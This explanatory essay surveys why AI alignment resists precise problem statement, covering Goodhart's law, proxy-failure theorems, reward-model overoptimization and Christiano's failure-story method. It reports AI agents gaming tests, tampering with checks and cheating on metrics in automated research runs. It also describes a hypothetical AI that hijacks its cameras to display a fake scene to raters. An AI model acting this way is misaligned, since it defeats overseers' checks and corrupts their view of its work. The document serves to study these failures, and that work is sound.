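# Why alignment is hard to state as a precise problem, and how precise stand-ins fail

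## What a precise problem is and what alignment lacks

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people intend, or in line with what people value. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) traces the field back at least to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Developers now treat alignment largely as engineering. They train models on human preferences or written principles, then test and monitor the result, but they have no agreed statement of the problem they are solving.

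A formal problem statement specifies the allowed inputs, the resources a solver may use and the test for success, so that someone other than the solver can check a claimed solution. Much of mathematics and computer science relies on such statements.

### A problem with every part filled in

Finding the shortest route through a network is a problem that can be stated precisely. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, joined by links, called edges. On a road map the vertices are junctions and the edges are roads, each with a length. Duan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *A Faster Directed Single-Source Shortest Path Algorithm*, state the problem in a few lines. The input is any graph with one-way edges and non-negative real lengths, together with a starting vertex. The algorithm may compare or add two lengths, taking a fixed time for each operation, and may do no other arithmetic on them.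 It succeeds if it outputs the exact distance from the start to every vertex, and a proof bounds its running time on every allowed input.

The answer depends on each of these clauses. The fast version of Edsger Dijkstra's algorithm takes time proportional to m + n log n on a graph with n vertices and m edges, and it also delivers the vertices in order of distance. Haeupler and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do better if that order is part of the required output. If only the distances are required, Duan and colleagues do better on sparse graphs, with a bound of m√(log n) + √(mn log n log log n). Nine months later, Gholami and Hajiaghayi (2026), in *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path and Minimum Cut, Almost*, reduced the expected time for graphs with two-way edges to m + n log log log n. They illustrate the difference between finding distances and ordering vertices with a star, in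 which a central vertex has a direct edge to each of the others. Finding the distances from the centre only requires reading each edge once, while ranking them requires sorting an arbitrary list of numbers.

The permitted operations matter just as much. If the lengths are whole numbers and the algorithm may use a computer's ordinary operations on them, Mikkel Thorup's 1999 algorithm solves the two-way case in linear time. Two people who disagree about whether any algorithm can be faster than Dijkstra's may have different problems in mind, and they can find the exact clause where their problem statements differ.

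### The blanks in "train an AI that does not deceive us"

The same three parts are much harder to fill in for a request that sounds just as clear.

| Part | Shortest routes | "Train an AI that does not deceive us" |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed inputs | Any graph with non-negative lengths, and a start | Some network, data and place of use; no agreed list of which ones count |
| Permitted resources | Comparing and adding lengths | Open: which facts about networks, people and the world a method may rely on, and how much extra it may cost |
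| Test for success | The exact distance to every vertex | Open: no agreed definition of deception and no reliable way to detect it |

Alignment is hard to state precisely partly because its input is a trained network together with the people it deals with and the world it acts in. Nobody can write all of that out, as they could a finite graph.

It is even harder to state a test for alignment. For example, a false statement is not enough to establish deception, since the system may be mistaken, and a string of true statements can still mislead. To call a statement deceptive, a checker has to know what the system took to be true. Outcomes don't show whether a system is aligned either. Großmann points out that an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one can happen to cause none. If people infer what was intended after seeing the result, they can call almost any harm "unintended",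 and misalignment becomes a label for failure in general. Großmann borrows a remedy from negligence law, which judges an act by what people could have known beforehand. He proposes fixing the target first and then assessing the system against it.

Großmann lists instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values as possible targets for alignment, following distinctions drawn by the philosopher Iason Gabriel. These can conflict, differ between people, and change over time, partly because of the AI systems themselves. Großmann concludes that alignment is not well defined. This is a strong objection to the aim "align AI with human values", but a weaker one to a narrow aim such as honesty, because people who disagree about most values may still agree that they do not want their software to deceive them. Großmann also accepts that narrow, well-specified objectives can be achievable under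 restricted conditions.

Paul Christiano, a theoretical alignment researcher, posed a narrower problem in a 2021 essay. He set aside the full range of human values and asked only how to avoid an "egregiously misaligned" AI, one that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He aims for worst-case alignment, which means finding a training method that avoids this outcome in every plausible situation, not just the likely ones. Building nothing useful would trivially solve this problem, so he also requires the method to be competitive, meaning that it costs little more and performs little worse than the unaligned method it replaces.

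Even after this narrowing, Christiano called the problem statement "incredibly imprecise". In reply to readers who think the task impossible, he argued that people surprisingly often either solve a theoretical problem or find a clear account of why it has no solution. But he gave the imprecision as a big reason to doubt that this will happen with alignment. He rejects a method whenever he can tell a plausible story of how it fails, so he needs to know what makes a story plausible. He also needs to know which assumptions about reality an algorithm may use. These are roughly like asking which graphs and which operations are allowed in the shortest-route problem.

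Christiano did not think this was fatal. He felt that full precision is not essential to why theoretical problems tend to be soluble, and that researchers are groping towards some precise problem. He presented these as hunches about how research goes, putting the chance of finding a strategy that looks as if it works at 25–50%. The second hunch is perhaps easier to doubt, because several precise problems may lie near the vague one, and researchers could solve the wrong one and mistake that for success.

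### Proxies and Goodhart's law

People who cannot state what they want usually put something measurable in its place, called a proxy. In 2000, for example, the British government set out to cut the longest wait for inpatient treatment from around 18 months to 6 by the end of 2005. According to *Space, place and (waiting) time*, a study of health policy, waiting times began to fall, but overall hospital activity hardly rose. Hospitals were meeting the targets by treating the patients who had waited longest ahead of those with more urgent needs.

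The economist Charles Goodhart described the general pattern in a 1975 article on monetary policy: a regularity in the statistics tends to break down once policymakers try to use it for control. The better-known wording is Marilyn Strathern's: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* sets out both versions and explains that people change their behaviour in response to the measure, which spoils it.

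Goodhart's law, in this plain form, is that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people make it the target. Proxy failure is stronger, because pushing the proxy higher makes the true goal worse, as happened to the urgent patients. Whether either happens depends a good deal on optimisation pressure, which is how hard and how widely a search looks for high scores. For instance, *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* found that hospitals got better at gaming the target the longer it was in place.

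### Two places where a proxy enters

In AI alignment, a proxy can be the objective a developer gives an AI system or the problem statement someone gives human or machine researchers. Both can fail in the way the waiting-time target did.

The objective is the better-known case. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) writes r\*(x, y) for the true quality of an output y as a response to an input x. Nobody observes r\*, so training uses a proxy reward r̃(x, y), which developers build from human ratings, AI ratings or automatic checks. Problems arise when r̃ ranks outputs differently from r\*. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) give the example of a self-driving car, where the goal is safe and comfortable driving and the proxy is imitation of human drivers. One model is slightly better at predicting how a human would steer on wide, empty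 roads, and another handles rare hazards better. Because hazards are rare, the first model can get the better score while being catastrophically worse to ride in.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua note that proofs are the exception, because the gap can vanish when the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem and a sound proof checker decides success. Software tests don't guarantee this. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes agents that hard-code answers to the automated tests that check their work or tamper with the tests, sometimes against explicit instructions.

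Capabilities researchers can run a benchmark to see whether a model improved. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) observe in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment researchers have no such signal, because they care about whether a deployed model takes misaligned actions and cannot safely deploy a dangerous model to find out. Alignment researchers instead use substitutes such as honesty tests and experiments with weaker models, and then have to judge how much the results show about a deployed model's behavior.

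Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, show what it takes to fill in the blanks. They set AI agents to reduce ten failures in small open models, deception among them. The inputs are a named model and a set of public benchmarks. The resources are about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor per attempt, with no benchmark data and no training data from stronger models. For each benchmark the score is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the new model closes:

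(new score − untrained score) / (perfect score − untrained score)

The agents maximise the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that leaves even one benchmark unimproved scores zero. A method also fails if it significantly harms general ability. A further benchmark stays hidden from the agents. A machine can work on this problem, and for all ten failures the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

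Deception here has a narrow definition, "stating something it privately knows to be false when pressured". This excludes lies told without pressure, misleading truths, and much of the long-range strategy that worried Christiano. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and do not extend their result to alignment in general. They also caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, and others built training data to imitate the benchmark.

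*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) posed a different problem, which was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. This is a small-scale version of people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. A score of 0 means no improvement on the weak teacher, and 1 means the strong model does as well as it would with correct labels. Two of the researchers reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning earlier methods, while nine AI agents reached 0.97 in five days. On the mathematics data, however, agents noticed that the most common answer to a question was often the right one, which let them score well without solving the problem. The main result came from chat data, where such tricks were harder to use, and the best method also worked on mathematics and code. But when the team tried another of the top methods on a production model, the gain was half a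 point, within the noise. They suspect their own implementation, so this is weak evidence against the method, but it does show that much work can remain between solving the stated problem and using the solution as intended.

Human review is only a partial safeguard. In one case study in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a researcher who knew the task well missed that an AI worker had spent part of its time gaming the metric. As machines take over the execution, more of the difficulty lies in stating the problem. According to Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, the main bottleneck is turning fuzzy concerns into precise questions and judging whether a formalisation captures the right concern.

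A repair at one level can also move the gap to the other. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose replacing the single training objective with many separate requirements, each with its own loss measure, examples and threshold, and asking how likely a system is to violate a requirement it has not encountered before. This guards against a system that fits only its training requirements. But somebody has to choose the pool of requirements, and a concern left out of the pool has no effect on the result. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge this and leave open how to choose faithful requirements.

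### One attempt at a complete statement

In 2018 G Gordon Worley tried to write the whole problem down. The attempt begins with an AI, A, humanity, H, and a set of options, X. Each side has a utility function, which assigns a higher number to an option the more that side prefers it. A is aligned with H over X if, for all options x and y,

U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y) implies U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y).

In the accompanying text, Worley wants A to prefer whatever H prefers, and to be free to have any preference where H is indifferent. The formula ensures neither. An AI that is indifferent between all options gives them all the same number, so the right-hand side always holds and the AI counts as aligned with anybody. Where H is indifferent, the condition applies in both directions and forces A to be indifferent too. Replacing both inequality signs with < would fix both problems.

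Worley's own revisions addressed other weaknesses. People's preferences are too inconsistent for utility functions, so Worley uses a looser ordering instead. The options being ranked might be actions, beliefs or outcomes, so Worley treats them all as objects of thought, on the contestable assumption that any true AI will be conscious. And since neither side has direct access to the other's thoughts, each needs a model of the other. The fifth and last version requires that A's preferences follow its model of H's preferences, and that H's preferences follow H's model of A's. The first condition is meant to stop A from merely appearing aligned, and the second to give H a way of knowing whether A is aligned. As written, though, neither condition requires the models to be accurate, so an AI and the people overseeing it could satisfy both while misunderstanding each other.

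So a complete statement has to specify whose preferences count, over which options, how each side knows about the other, and what relation must hold between them. Worley's version addresses all of these but leaves most of the table above blank. It defines a property without giving a training method, a budget or a procedure for determining either side's preferences, so a solver would not know where to start.

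Posing an alignment problem that a solver can start on takes several steps. If the statement relies on a proxy, its author needs to know when optimising that proxy does harm. The author also has to make the decisions Christiano left open, about which failure stories count as plausible and what an algorithm may assume about the world. The central terms need definitions that hold up when a capable system searches for gaps in them. The problem of getting a model to report what it knows is a hard test of all these choices. Once the statement is formal, someone has to check that it matches what its author meant. It is less clear how much of this has to be done before work on the problem starts. Cryptographers began with vague worries and reached definitions later, and researchers who study the inside of neural networks are working with half-defined terms now.

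## When optimising a stand-in for the goal does harm

Most proxies are useful. A school that raises its exam results a little has usually taught its pupils a little more. Further effort to improve the proxy may help the goal less than expected, stop helping it, or damage it. Researchers have worked out fairly exact conditions for each of these outcomes, which depend on why the proxy differs from the goal.

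### Four ways a proxy comes apart from its goal

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms behind such failures. A failure is regressional when selecting for a high score also selects for the error in the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best one, because height is only part of ability. Manheim and Garrabrant think nobody can avoid this kind of failure, since every inexact measure contains some error.

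An extremal failure occurs when optimising a proxy leads outside the range in which people observed its link to the goal. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds its design limit, so a method of predicting storm damage from its readings that works on ordinary days will underestimate the damage from a hurricane.

A causal failure comes from acting on the measure. A teacher who alters pupils' marks raises the marks without teaching them anything. This can happen even to people who understand the system well. Wind speed is a good guide to where to build windmills, but building many in one place slows the wind.

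Adversarial failures require a second party with its own goals. In the usual story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

These often occur together. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* sorts language model failures by what the model exploits: surface features such as length and flattery, invented reasoning that leads to a checkable answer, the biases of the judge, or the test files and tools around the task. The survey attributes all of them to compression, meaning that a single score gives the same mark to outputs of very different quality, such as a valid argument and a convincing fake, and a strong search drifts towards whichever is easier to produce. This explanation is a hypothesis rather than a theorem. Neither it nor the taxonomy gives a threshold at which more optimisation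 turns from useful to harmful, which would take a quantitative model to find.

### Features the proxy leaves out

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example that can be checked by hand. Two things matter, x and y, which might be happiness and beauty, and the true value of a state is x + y. Resources are scarce, so only states with 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 are feasible, and neither quantity can fall below zero. In the best state, 2^x and 2^y are both 10, so x and y are each about 3.32 and the total is about 6.64. But beauty is hard to measure, so somebody maximises only happiness, x.

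Suppose the world starts at (3, 3), with a true value of 6. Because 2^3 + 2^3 is 16, below the limit of 20, x can rise to 3.58 without lowering y, which brings the true value to 6.58. After that, x can rise only if y falls, and each unit of y given up raises x by less. Lowering y from 3 to 2 raises x by 0.42, lowering it from 2 to 1 raises x by 0.17, and lowering it from 1 to 0 raises x by 0.08. The search makes all of these trades because y has no weight in the proxy. It ends near (4.25, 0), with a true value of 4.25.

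A search that starts at (2, 2), where the value is 4, ends in the same corner with a slightly higher value. So whether the proxy does harm depends on what we compare the result with. Neth defines ideal proxy loss as the best achievable value minus the value at the proxy's maximum. Here that is about 2.40 wherever the search begins. Actual proxy loss uses the starting value instead of the best achievable one, so it is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25, a small gain, from (2, 2).

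The example is an instance of a general model that *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses to represent a person who gives an AI system an incomplete objective. A state of the world is a list of L attributes, each with a lowest possible value. The person's utility U and a cost function C both rise with every attribute, and a state is feasible only if C ≤ 0. The proxy depends on fewer than L of the attributes and rises with each of those. The AI system can change the state in any way, and does so step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

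Their first theorem is that if the search settles on a state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value there. The proof is by contradiction. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free resources without changing the proxy. Using those resources to increase an included attribute would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been the proxy's maximum.

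Pushing an attribute to its minimum does not always do harm, though. In another of Neth's examples, the true value is x + 2y, the proxy is y, and the budget is x + y ≤ 5. Optimising the proxy puts the whole budget into y and leaves x at zero, which also maximises the true value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition called compactness. It holds if, for every utility level u, the set of states that satisfy C ≤ 0 and have utility of at least u is closed and bounded. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or bad. They prove that compactness holds exactly when harm is guaranteed, meaning that for every level u, every incomplete proxy and every attribute the proxy omits, there is some floor low enough that optimisation ends with utility no higher than u.

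The set is likely to be compact when returns diminish. The paper measures returns by an attribute's sensitivity, which is the extra utility from a small increase in the attribute divided by the extra cost. If every attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, and two technical conditions hold, the set is compact. The paper illustrates the model with a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Whichever two of these the proxy includes, total utility eventually falls below its starting level.

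Neth objects that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak to explain actual harm because the theorem only covers floors that are low enough. The example above satisfies compactness, yet the search from (2, 2) does no damage, because y cannot fall below zero. Compactness is too strong because no utility function with a lower limit can satisfy it, and surely a proxy can do harm even when utility has a lower limit. If we replace x + y with a function that squeezes the same totals into the range from 0 to 1, every state keeps its rank and the search ends in the same bad corner, but compactness fails.

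Neth proposes two conditions instead. Minimal Balance holds if, in every feasible state with the highest true value, at least one unmentioned feature is above its floor. Maximising the proxy then misses the best outcome, by the theorem on unmentioned attributes. Actual Balance is a stronger condition about the starting point. It holds if some unmentioned feature is above its floor today and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then leaves the world worse off than doing nothing. In the worked example, Minimal Balance holds throughout. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), because no state with y = 0 is worth more than 4.25, but fails at (2, 2).

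Actual Balance nearly restates its conclusion, so it offers little independent evidence that proxies are dangerous. But someone choosing a proxy can use it to ask whether the world would be worse than it is now if a particular omitted feature fell to its minimum, whatever else improved. For a university department that counts publications, the omitted feature might be the significance of the papers, and most academics could answer the question.

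All of this describes where a search ends up, not how fast it gets there, and assumes that the search controls every feature. A weaker optimiser might stop while optimising the proxy is still doing good, as the search from (3, 3) does if it halts at 6.58.

### Errors in the tail

A proxy can also cover everything that matters and measure it with error. Let the score be M = V + N, where V is the true value and N is independent noise, and let both follow a standard normal curve, with average 0 and variance 1. The expected true value of a candidate with score m is

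m × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(N)) = m/2.

A score of 4 therefore implies an expected true value of 2, and noise accounts for the other 2. In this regressional case, the winner's true value tends to fall short of its score, but candidates with higher scores are still better on average, however strong the selection.

That reassuring result depends on the noise having thin tails. The tail of a distribution is the part far from its average, and it is heavy if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, as with financial returns. Suppose V is unchanged but the noise follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails. Averaging over the combinations of value and noise that add up to each score then gives these figures.

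| Score | Expected true value with normal noise | Expected true value with heavy-tailed noise |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

With heavy-tailed noise, the expected true value peaks at a score a little above 3 and then falls towards 0, the average for a candidate chosen at random. A score of 100 requires an extreme draw, and such draws almost always come from the noise. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version for independent noise whose tails are sufficiently heavier than those of the true value. As the required score rises, the expected true value of the candidates who reach it returns to the ordinary average. "Catastrophic" may be too strong a word for this, since the selection achieves nothing but doesn't make things worse.

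Even a tiny amount of heavy-tailed noise in a score can cancel the benefit of selecting candidates by it. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) took a goal with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and added noise that followed a power law, a common heavy-tailed form, to produce the score. The noise's standard deviation was 1/256 of the goal's, so score and goal had a correlation above 0.9999. As they raised the minimum score for selection, the average goal value of the selected candidates rose, then dropped sharply to its level without selection.

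The drop occurs because the noise follows a power law. In this example, noise that exceeds a large amount x averages about 1.67x, so the average overshoot grows in proportion to x. Candidates with a low goal value need more noise to reach the threshold, and those that reach it overshoot by more on average. Among the top scorers, a higher score therefore tends to mean a lower goal value.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang use their examples to derive a rough warning for noise with thick tails. Selecting a smaller share of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between score and goal, can be counterproductive. This threshold is nearly half the candidates at a correlation of 0.9 and about 14% at 0.99. Selecting only the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. The thresholds vary with the distributions, and a much smaller share can be selected safely when the noise is normal. Few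 real measures correlate this closely with their goals, which is one reason some researchers ask for a stricter relationship than correlation, such as high mutual information.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give names to the possible outcomes.

| Outcome | What happens as the required score rises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Score and goal stay correlated among those selected, and the average goal approaches its maximum | Heavy-tailed goal, independent thin-tailed noise |
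| Benign | The correlation fades, but the average goal still approaches its maximum | Normal goal, normal noise |
| Weak | The average goal stays below some level short of its maximum | Thin-tailed goal, independent heavy-tailed noise |
| Strong | The average goal falls to its minimum | Thin-tailed goal, with the heaviest noise where the goal is lowest |

The term "strong Goodhart" has no standard definition. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law "strong" whenever score and goal are negatively correlated among the top scorers, even if the goal's average value only returns to its ordinary level. Readers therefore have to check which definition a writer is using.

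The goal falls all the way to its minimum only if the noise depends on the goal. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, very large errors are likely only for candidates whose goal value is close to zero, so raising the threshold on the measure selects worse candidates. Noise with somewhat lighter tails makes the goal fall faster here, the opposite of what the independent case would suggest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which the expected goal falls without limit even though the noise averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal. The noise differs only in having thicker tails where the goal is worse. Optimising a measure can therefore be disastrous even when the measure is unbiased and its error variance is known.

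### Training against a model of human judgement

Developers face this problem when they train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. To limit the damage from errors in the reward, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This divergence is large when the new model often produces outputs that the original would almost never produce.

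Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can fail completely if the errors have heavy tails. A model can raise the combined probability of all outputs with a reward above some large number t to c/t, which increases the average reward by at least about c. The penalty is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability rose. With heavy tails, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so a large enough t makes the penalty arbitrarily small. The resulting model almost always behaves like the original but very occasionally produces an output with an extremely high reward. Its average reward can be enormous even though it is no more useful than the original. With thin-tailed, independent errors, this does not work, and loosening the penalty lets true utility grow without limit, provided that true utility has no ceiling.

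They then looked at two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The rewards for random text and for text from a chat model mostly looked thin-tailed, though one sample was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. A model that produced the best string 1% of the time would incur a large penalty and raise its average reward by less than 0.03. This is fair evidence that these two reward models were not prone to catastrophic Goodhart. It is weaker evidence about reward models in general, since a stronger search might find worse outputs, and heavy-tailed rewards are easy to imagine in other settings, such as trading.

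The standard experiment on the subject is an older one, from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). They wanted to track true quality while optimising a proxy, but collecting enough human judgements was too expensive. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans and called its score the gold score. They then used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They optimised against the proxies with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and with reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself.

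In both cases the gold score rose and then fell as the proxy score kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, they fitted the gold score with

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the proxy model and its data. The curve for best-of-n is a parabola. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and by twice that distance all the improvement is gone. They chose this formula from runs with n up to 1,000 and then tested it with n up to 60,000, where it predicted the results well. Bigger proxies and more training comparisons gave better gold scores. In their set-up the KL penalty worked like stopping early, with no measurable gain in the gold score reached at a given distance.

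The gold standard was itself a learned reward model, so strictly the experiment shows how one reward model's scores diverge from another's. It also used models from the GPT-3 generation, so we can infer little about present systems from its numbers. The shape of the curve remains more useful, as a clear example of proxy failure with every quantity measured.

Gao and colleagues pointed out that the gold score should have kept rising if the errors were independent normal noise. So either the errors had heavy tails or there was some other kind of failure. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depended on quality, because the reward models they tested looked thin-tailed, but they allow that OpenAI's models may have had heavier tails.

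A variant of their example shows how little dependence it takes. True values follow a standard normal curve, and the proxy is exact except for mediocre outputs, those with a true value between −1 and 1, where it adds normal noise with a variance of 4. This noise has thin tails and averages zero for every true value. Even so, an output with a score of 10 is almost certainly a mediocre one that got lucky, because noise of 9 or 10 is much less rare than a true value of 10. As the score rises without limit, the expected true value approaches 1 and stops there. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, but the very highest scores favour the top of the mediocre range. Their conclusion survives, since with independent noise there would be no limit at all.)

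### Proxies that are almost right

One response is to build better proxies. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask how good a proxy must be to rule out disaster. They imagine researchers who can guarantee that an agent's values resemble human values to a stated degree, then let the agent optimise the world with unlimited power. They call the agent's values catastrophic if this optimisation drives human value to the lowest available level, whatever search method the agent uses.

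In the simplest version there are finitely many states, and the agent disagrees with people about at most a share β of them. If people consider no state perfect, a catastrophic agent can stay within this limit whenever β allows a single disagreement. For example, a rail junction with two switches has four possible settings. An agent can agree with people about three of them and give the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains collide. With 20 switches there are more than a million settings, and one mistake is still enough. If people regard some states as perfect, β can be slightly larger before a catastrophic agent is possible, because that agent must also be wrong about all of those states.

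If states vary continuously, no test of this kind is strict enough. Suppose an agent passes if the probability that its values differ from human values by more than a tolerance α is below β. However small α and β are, some catastrophic proxy will pass. It matches human values almost everywhere but has a thin spike at the state humans value least, so the agent values that state most. Sampled states will almost never fall on the spike, but a powerful enough search for the maximum will find it.

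Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model only covers proxies that omit some of the attributes people care about. Cross and colleagues also consider proxies that include every attribute but weight them differently than people do. A state is efficient if no change can raise one attribute without lowering another. They show that any efficient state can result from optimising some proxy of this kind. For example, a restaurant agent whose proxy includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction may end up serving as many meals as possible to thoroughly dissatisfied customers.

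In Neth's two-feature world, the harm depends heavily on the size of the error in the proxy. If the proxy is 20x + y, the search still ends near (4.25, 0), with a true value of 4.25, even though the proxy includes both features. If the proxy is 2x + y, which mistakenly doubles the weight on x, the search ends near (3.74, 2.74), with a true value of 6.47, close to the maximum of 6.64.

Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but they don't claim that training is likely to produce them. They describe the spiked proxy as unnatural, and expect most natural proxies that pass a strong test to be well aligned. Estimating the risk would require a probability distribution over the values that training might instil, which nobody has. The theorems do undermine the argument that, because an agent agrees with us in nearly all the cases we sampled, it is safe to let it optimise as hard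 as it can.

Some small errors in a proxy reward arise naturally. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a proxy that gives a little reward for reaching an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step towards what people want. In its example, reaching the final goal gives a large reward M but sends the agent back to a common state where it spends a very long time. The proxy is correct except at the instrumental goal, where it gives M/20. Suppose M is 100 and a full round trip takes 1,000 steps. Reaching the final goal repeatedly then averages 0.1 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal averages 5, because the agent collects the mistaken reward at every step. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays there and never reaches the final goal again.

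*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues from results like these that developers can never specify their intentions exactly, that training never satisfies the specified objective exactly, and that harmful failure is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI under strong optimisation. It calls for a principled limit on how far developers optimise such systems, since nobody can tell in advance where further optimisation starts to do harm. The mathematics doesn't establish that failure is the default, because the outcome depends on the tails of the distributions and on the dependence between the true value and the errors, which nobody has measured for these systems. The claim that nobody can locate the danger point in advance is stronger, because in every example above, finding it requires knowing the true value or the distribution of the errors.

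### The true value that the theorems assume

The proposed remedies run into the same difficulty. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can reach the best state by repeatedly changing the proxy so that it always covers the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, while the AI system leaves the others unchanged. Neth objects that this requires measuring every attribute and how much each one matters, and that somebody who could do that would hardly need a proxy. Neth instead suggests optimising until things start getting worse, then stopping to look for a better proxy. This only requires knowing whether true value is rising or falling, but even that can be difficult when effects take years to appear or have other causes. An AI system would also have to let people switch it off.

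Cross and colleagues suggest quantilizers, which choose from the top share of options instead of taking the best one. A quantilizer can run without access to the true value, but choosing the share requires some information about it, because El-Mhamdi and Hoang's safe shares depend on the correlation between the proxy and the goal.

Each of these results starts from a function that gives the true value of every state or output. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call it U, Kwa and colleagues call it V, and Gao and colleagues use a network they can query. Neth accepts that nobody can write the true utility function down but still assumes it exists. The results differ in how much they require of this function. The tail theorems require the most, a probability distribution over true values and errors that extends to extremes nobody has sampled. Compactness requires utility on a numerical scale, although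 the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states, and Minimal Balance requires only the set of best states.

A statement of the alignment problem usually doesn't even include a ranking of outcomes. Each of Großmann's possible targets, from instructions to values, would rank outcomes differently. Until somebody chooses a target, a proxy's error has no definite size, so the distribution of errors has no tail to measure. Kwa and colleagues could examine the tails of the rewards directly, but had to infer those of the errors. A narrow aim such as honesty still leaves some of this choice open. Before deciding whether an honesty score is safe to maximise, its designers would need to say, for instance, whether a model that never states a falsehood but withholds half of what it knows is better or worse than current models.

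## Deciding which failure stories count as plausible

To calculate where a training method starts to do harm, researchers would need a function that gives the true value of its results. Without one, they can still look for a failure story, which describes how the method could end in egregious misalignment or an uncompetitive system. Christiano proposed this approach in his 2021 essay *My research methodology*, which set out the problem of worst-case alignment. He rejects a training method if he finds a single plausible failure story for it.

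### The procedure

Christiano starts from an ordinary training method with no protection against misalignment, which gives him a benchmark for cost and performance. He then proposes a method that he hopes is safer and tries to tell a story in which it fails. If he can't find one, he specifies the algorithm more fully, because detail makes it easier to attack. If he finds one, he adds detail to the story, for example by asking what task the system was learning or how exactly it fooled people. The details may show that the story contradicts itself or something he knows about the world.

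He drops the story if it turns out to be inconsistent. Otherwise, he looks for an algorithm that can handle it, using the story as a guide to the difficulty. When every algorithm he knows looks doomed and he has no new ideas, he goes back and examines the stories harder, and he may add an assumption about the world that excludes some of them.

He would accept either of two outcomes. In the first, he has a precise algorithm and nobody can tell a failure story about it, so developers should build it and see how it works in practice. In the second, he has combined the failure stories about particular algorithms into a general account of why alignment might be impossible. That account would at least identify some simple hard cases and show what further facts about the world a working method would have to rely on.

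Christiano's estimate of 25–50% is for the first end state. At best, he expected some convincing arguments for safety, backed by years of failed attempts to find a plausible failure story, rather than a proof. He also thought the practical work remaining after that would be far greater than the theoretical work.

One reader compared the procedure with the computer scientist Nancy Lynch's advice on impossibility proofs. Lynch recommends alternating between working on the proof and looking for an algorithm, switching each time you get stuck, because a task that looks impossible may turn out to be possible.

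### Hacked cameras

Christiano's first example is an AI system that gets its input from cameras and acts through motors. Developers train one model to predict what the cameras will show after a given series of actions. People watch the predicted videos and rate them, and a second model is trained to predict their ratings. The system then searches for the series of actions whose video has the highest predicted rating.

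In the failure story, the predictive model represents the world more accurately than people understand it. Some plans gain influence in ways that the model represents but nobody watching would notice. The system could use this influence to take over the cameras and show a fiction that can look better than any future that could really happen. A search for the best-looking video will therefore tend to choose such a plan. In an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Christiano pictured a nice little village set up in front of the camera while the rest of the world is in a terrible state.

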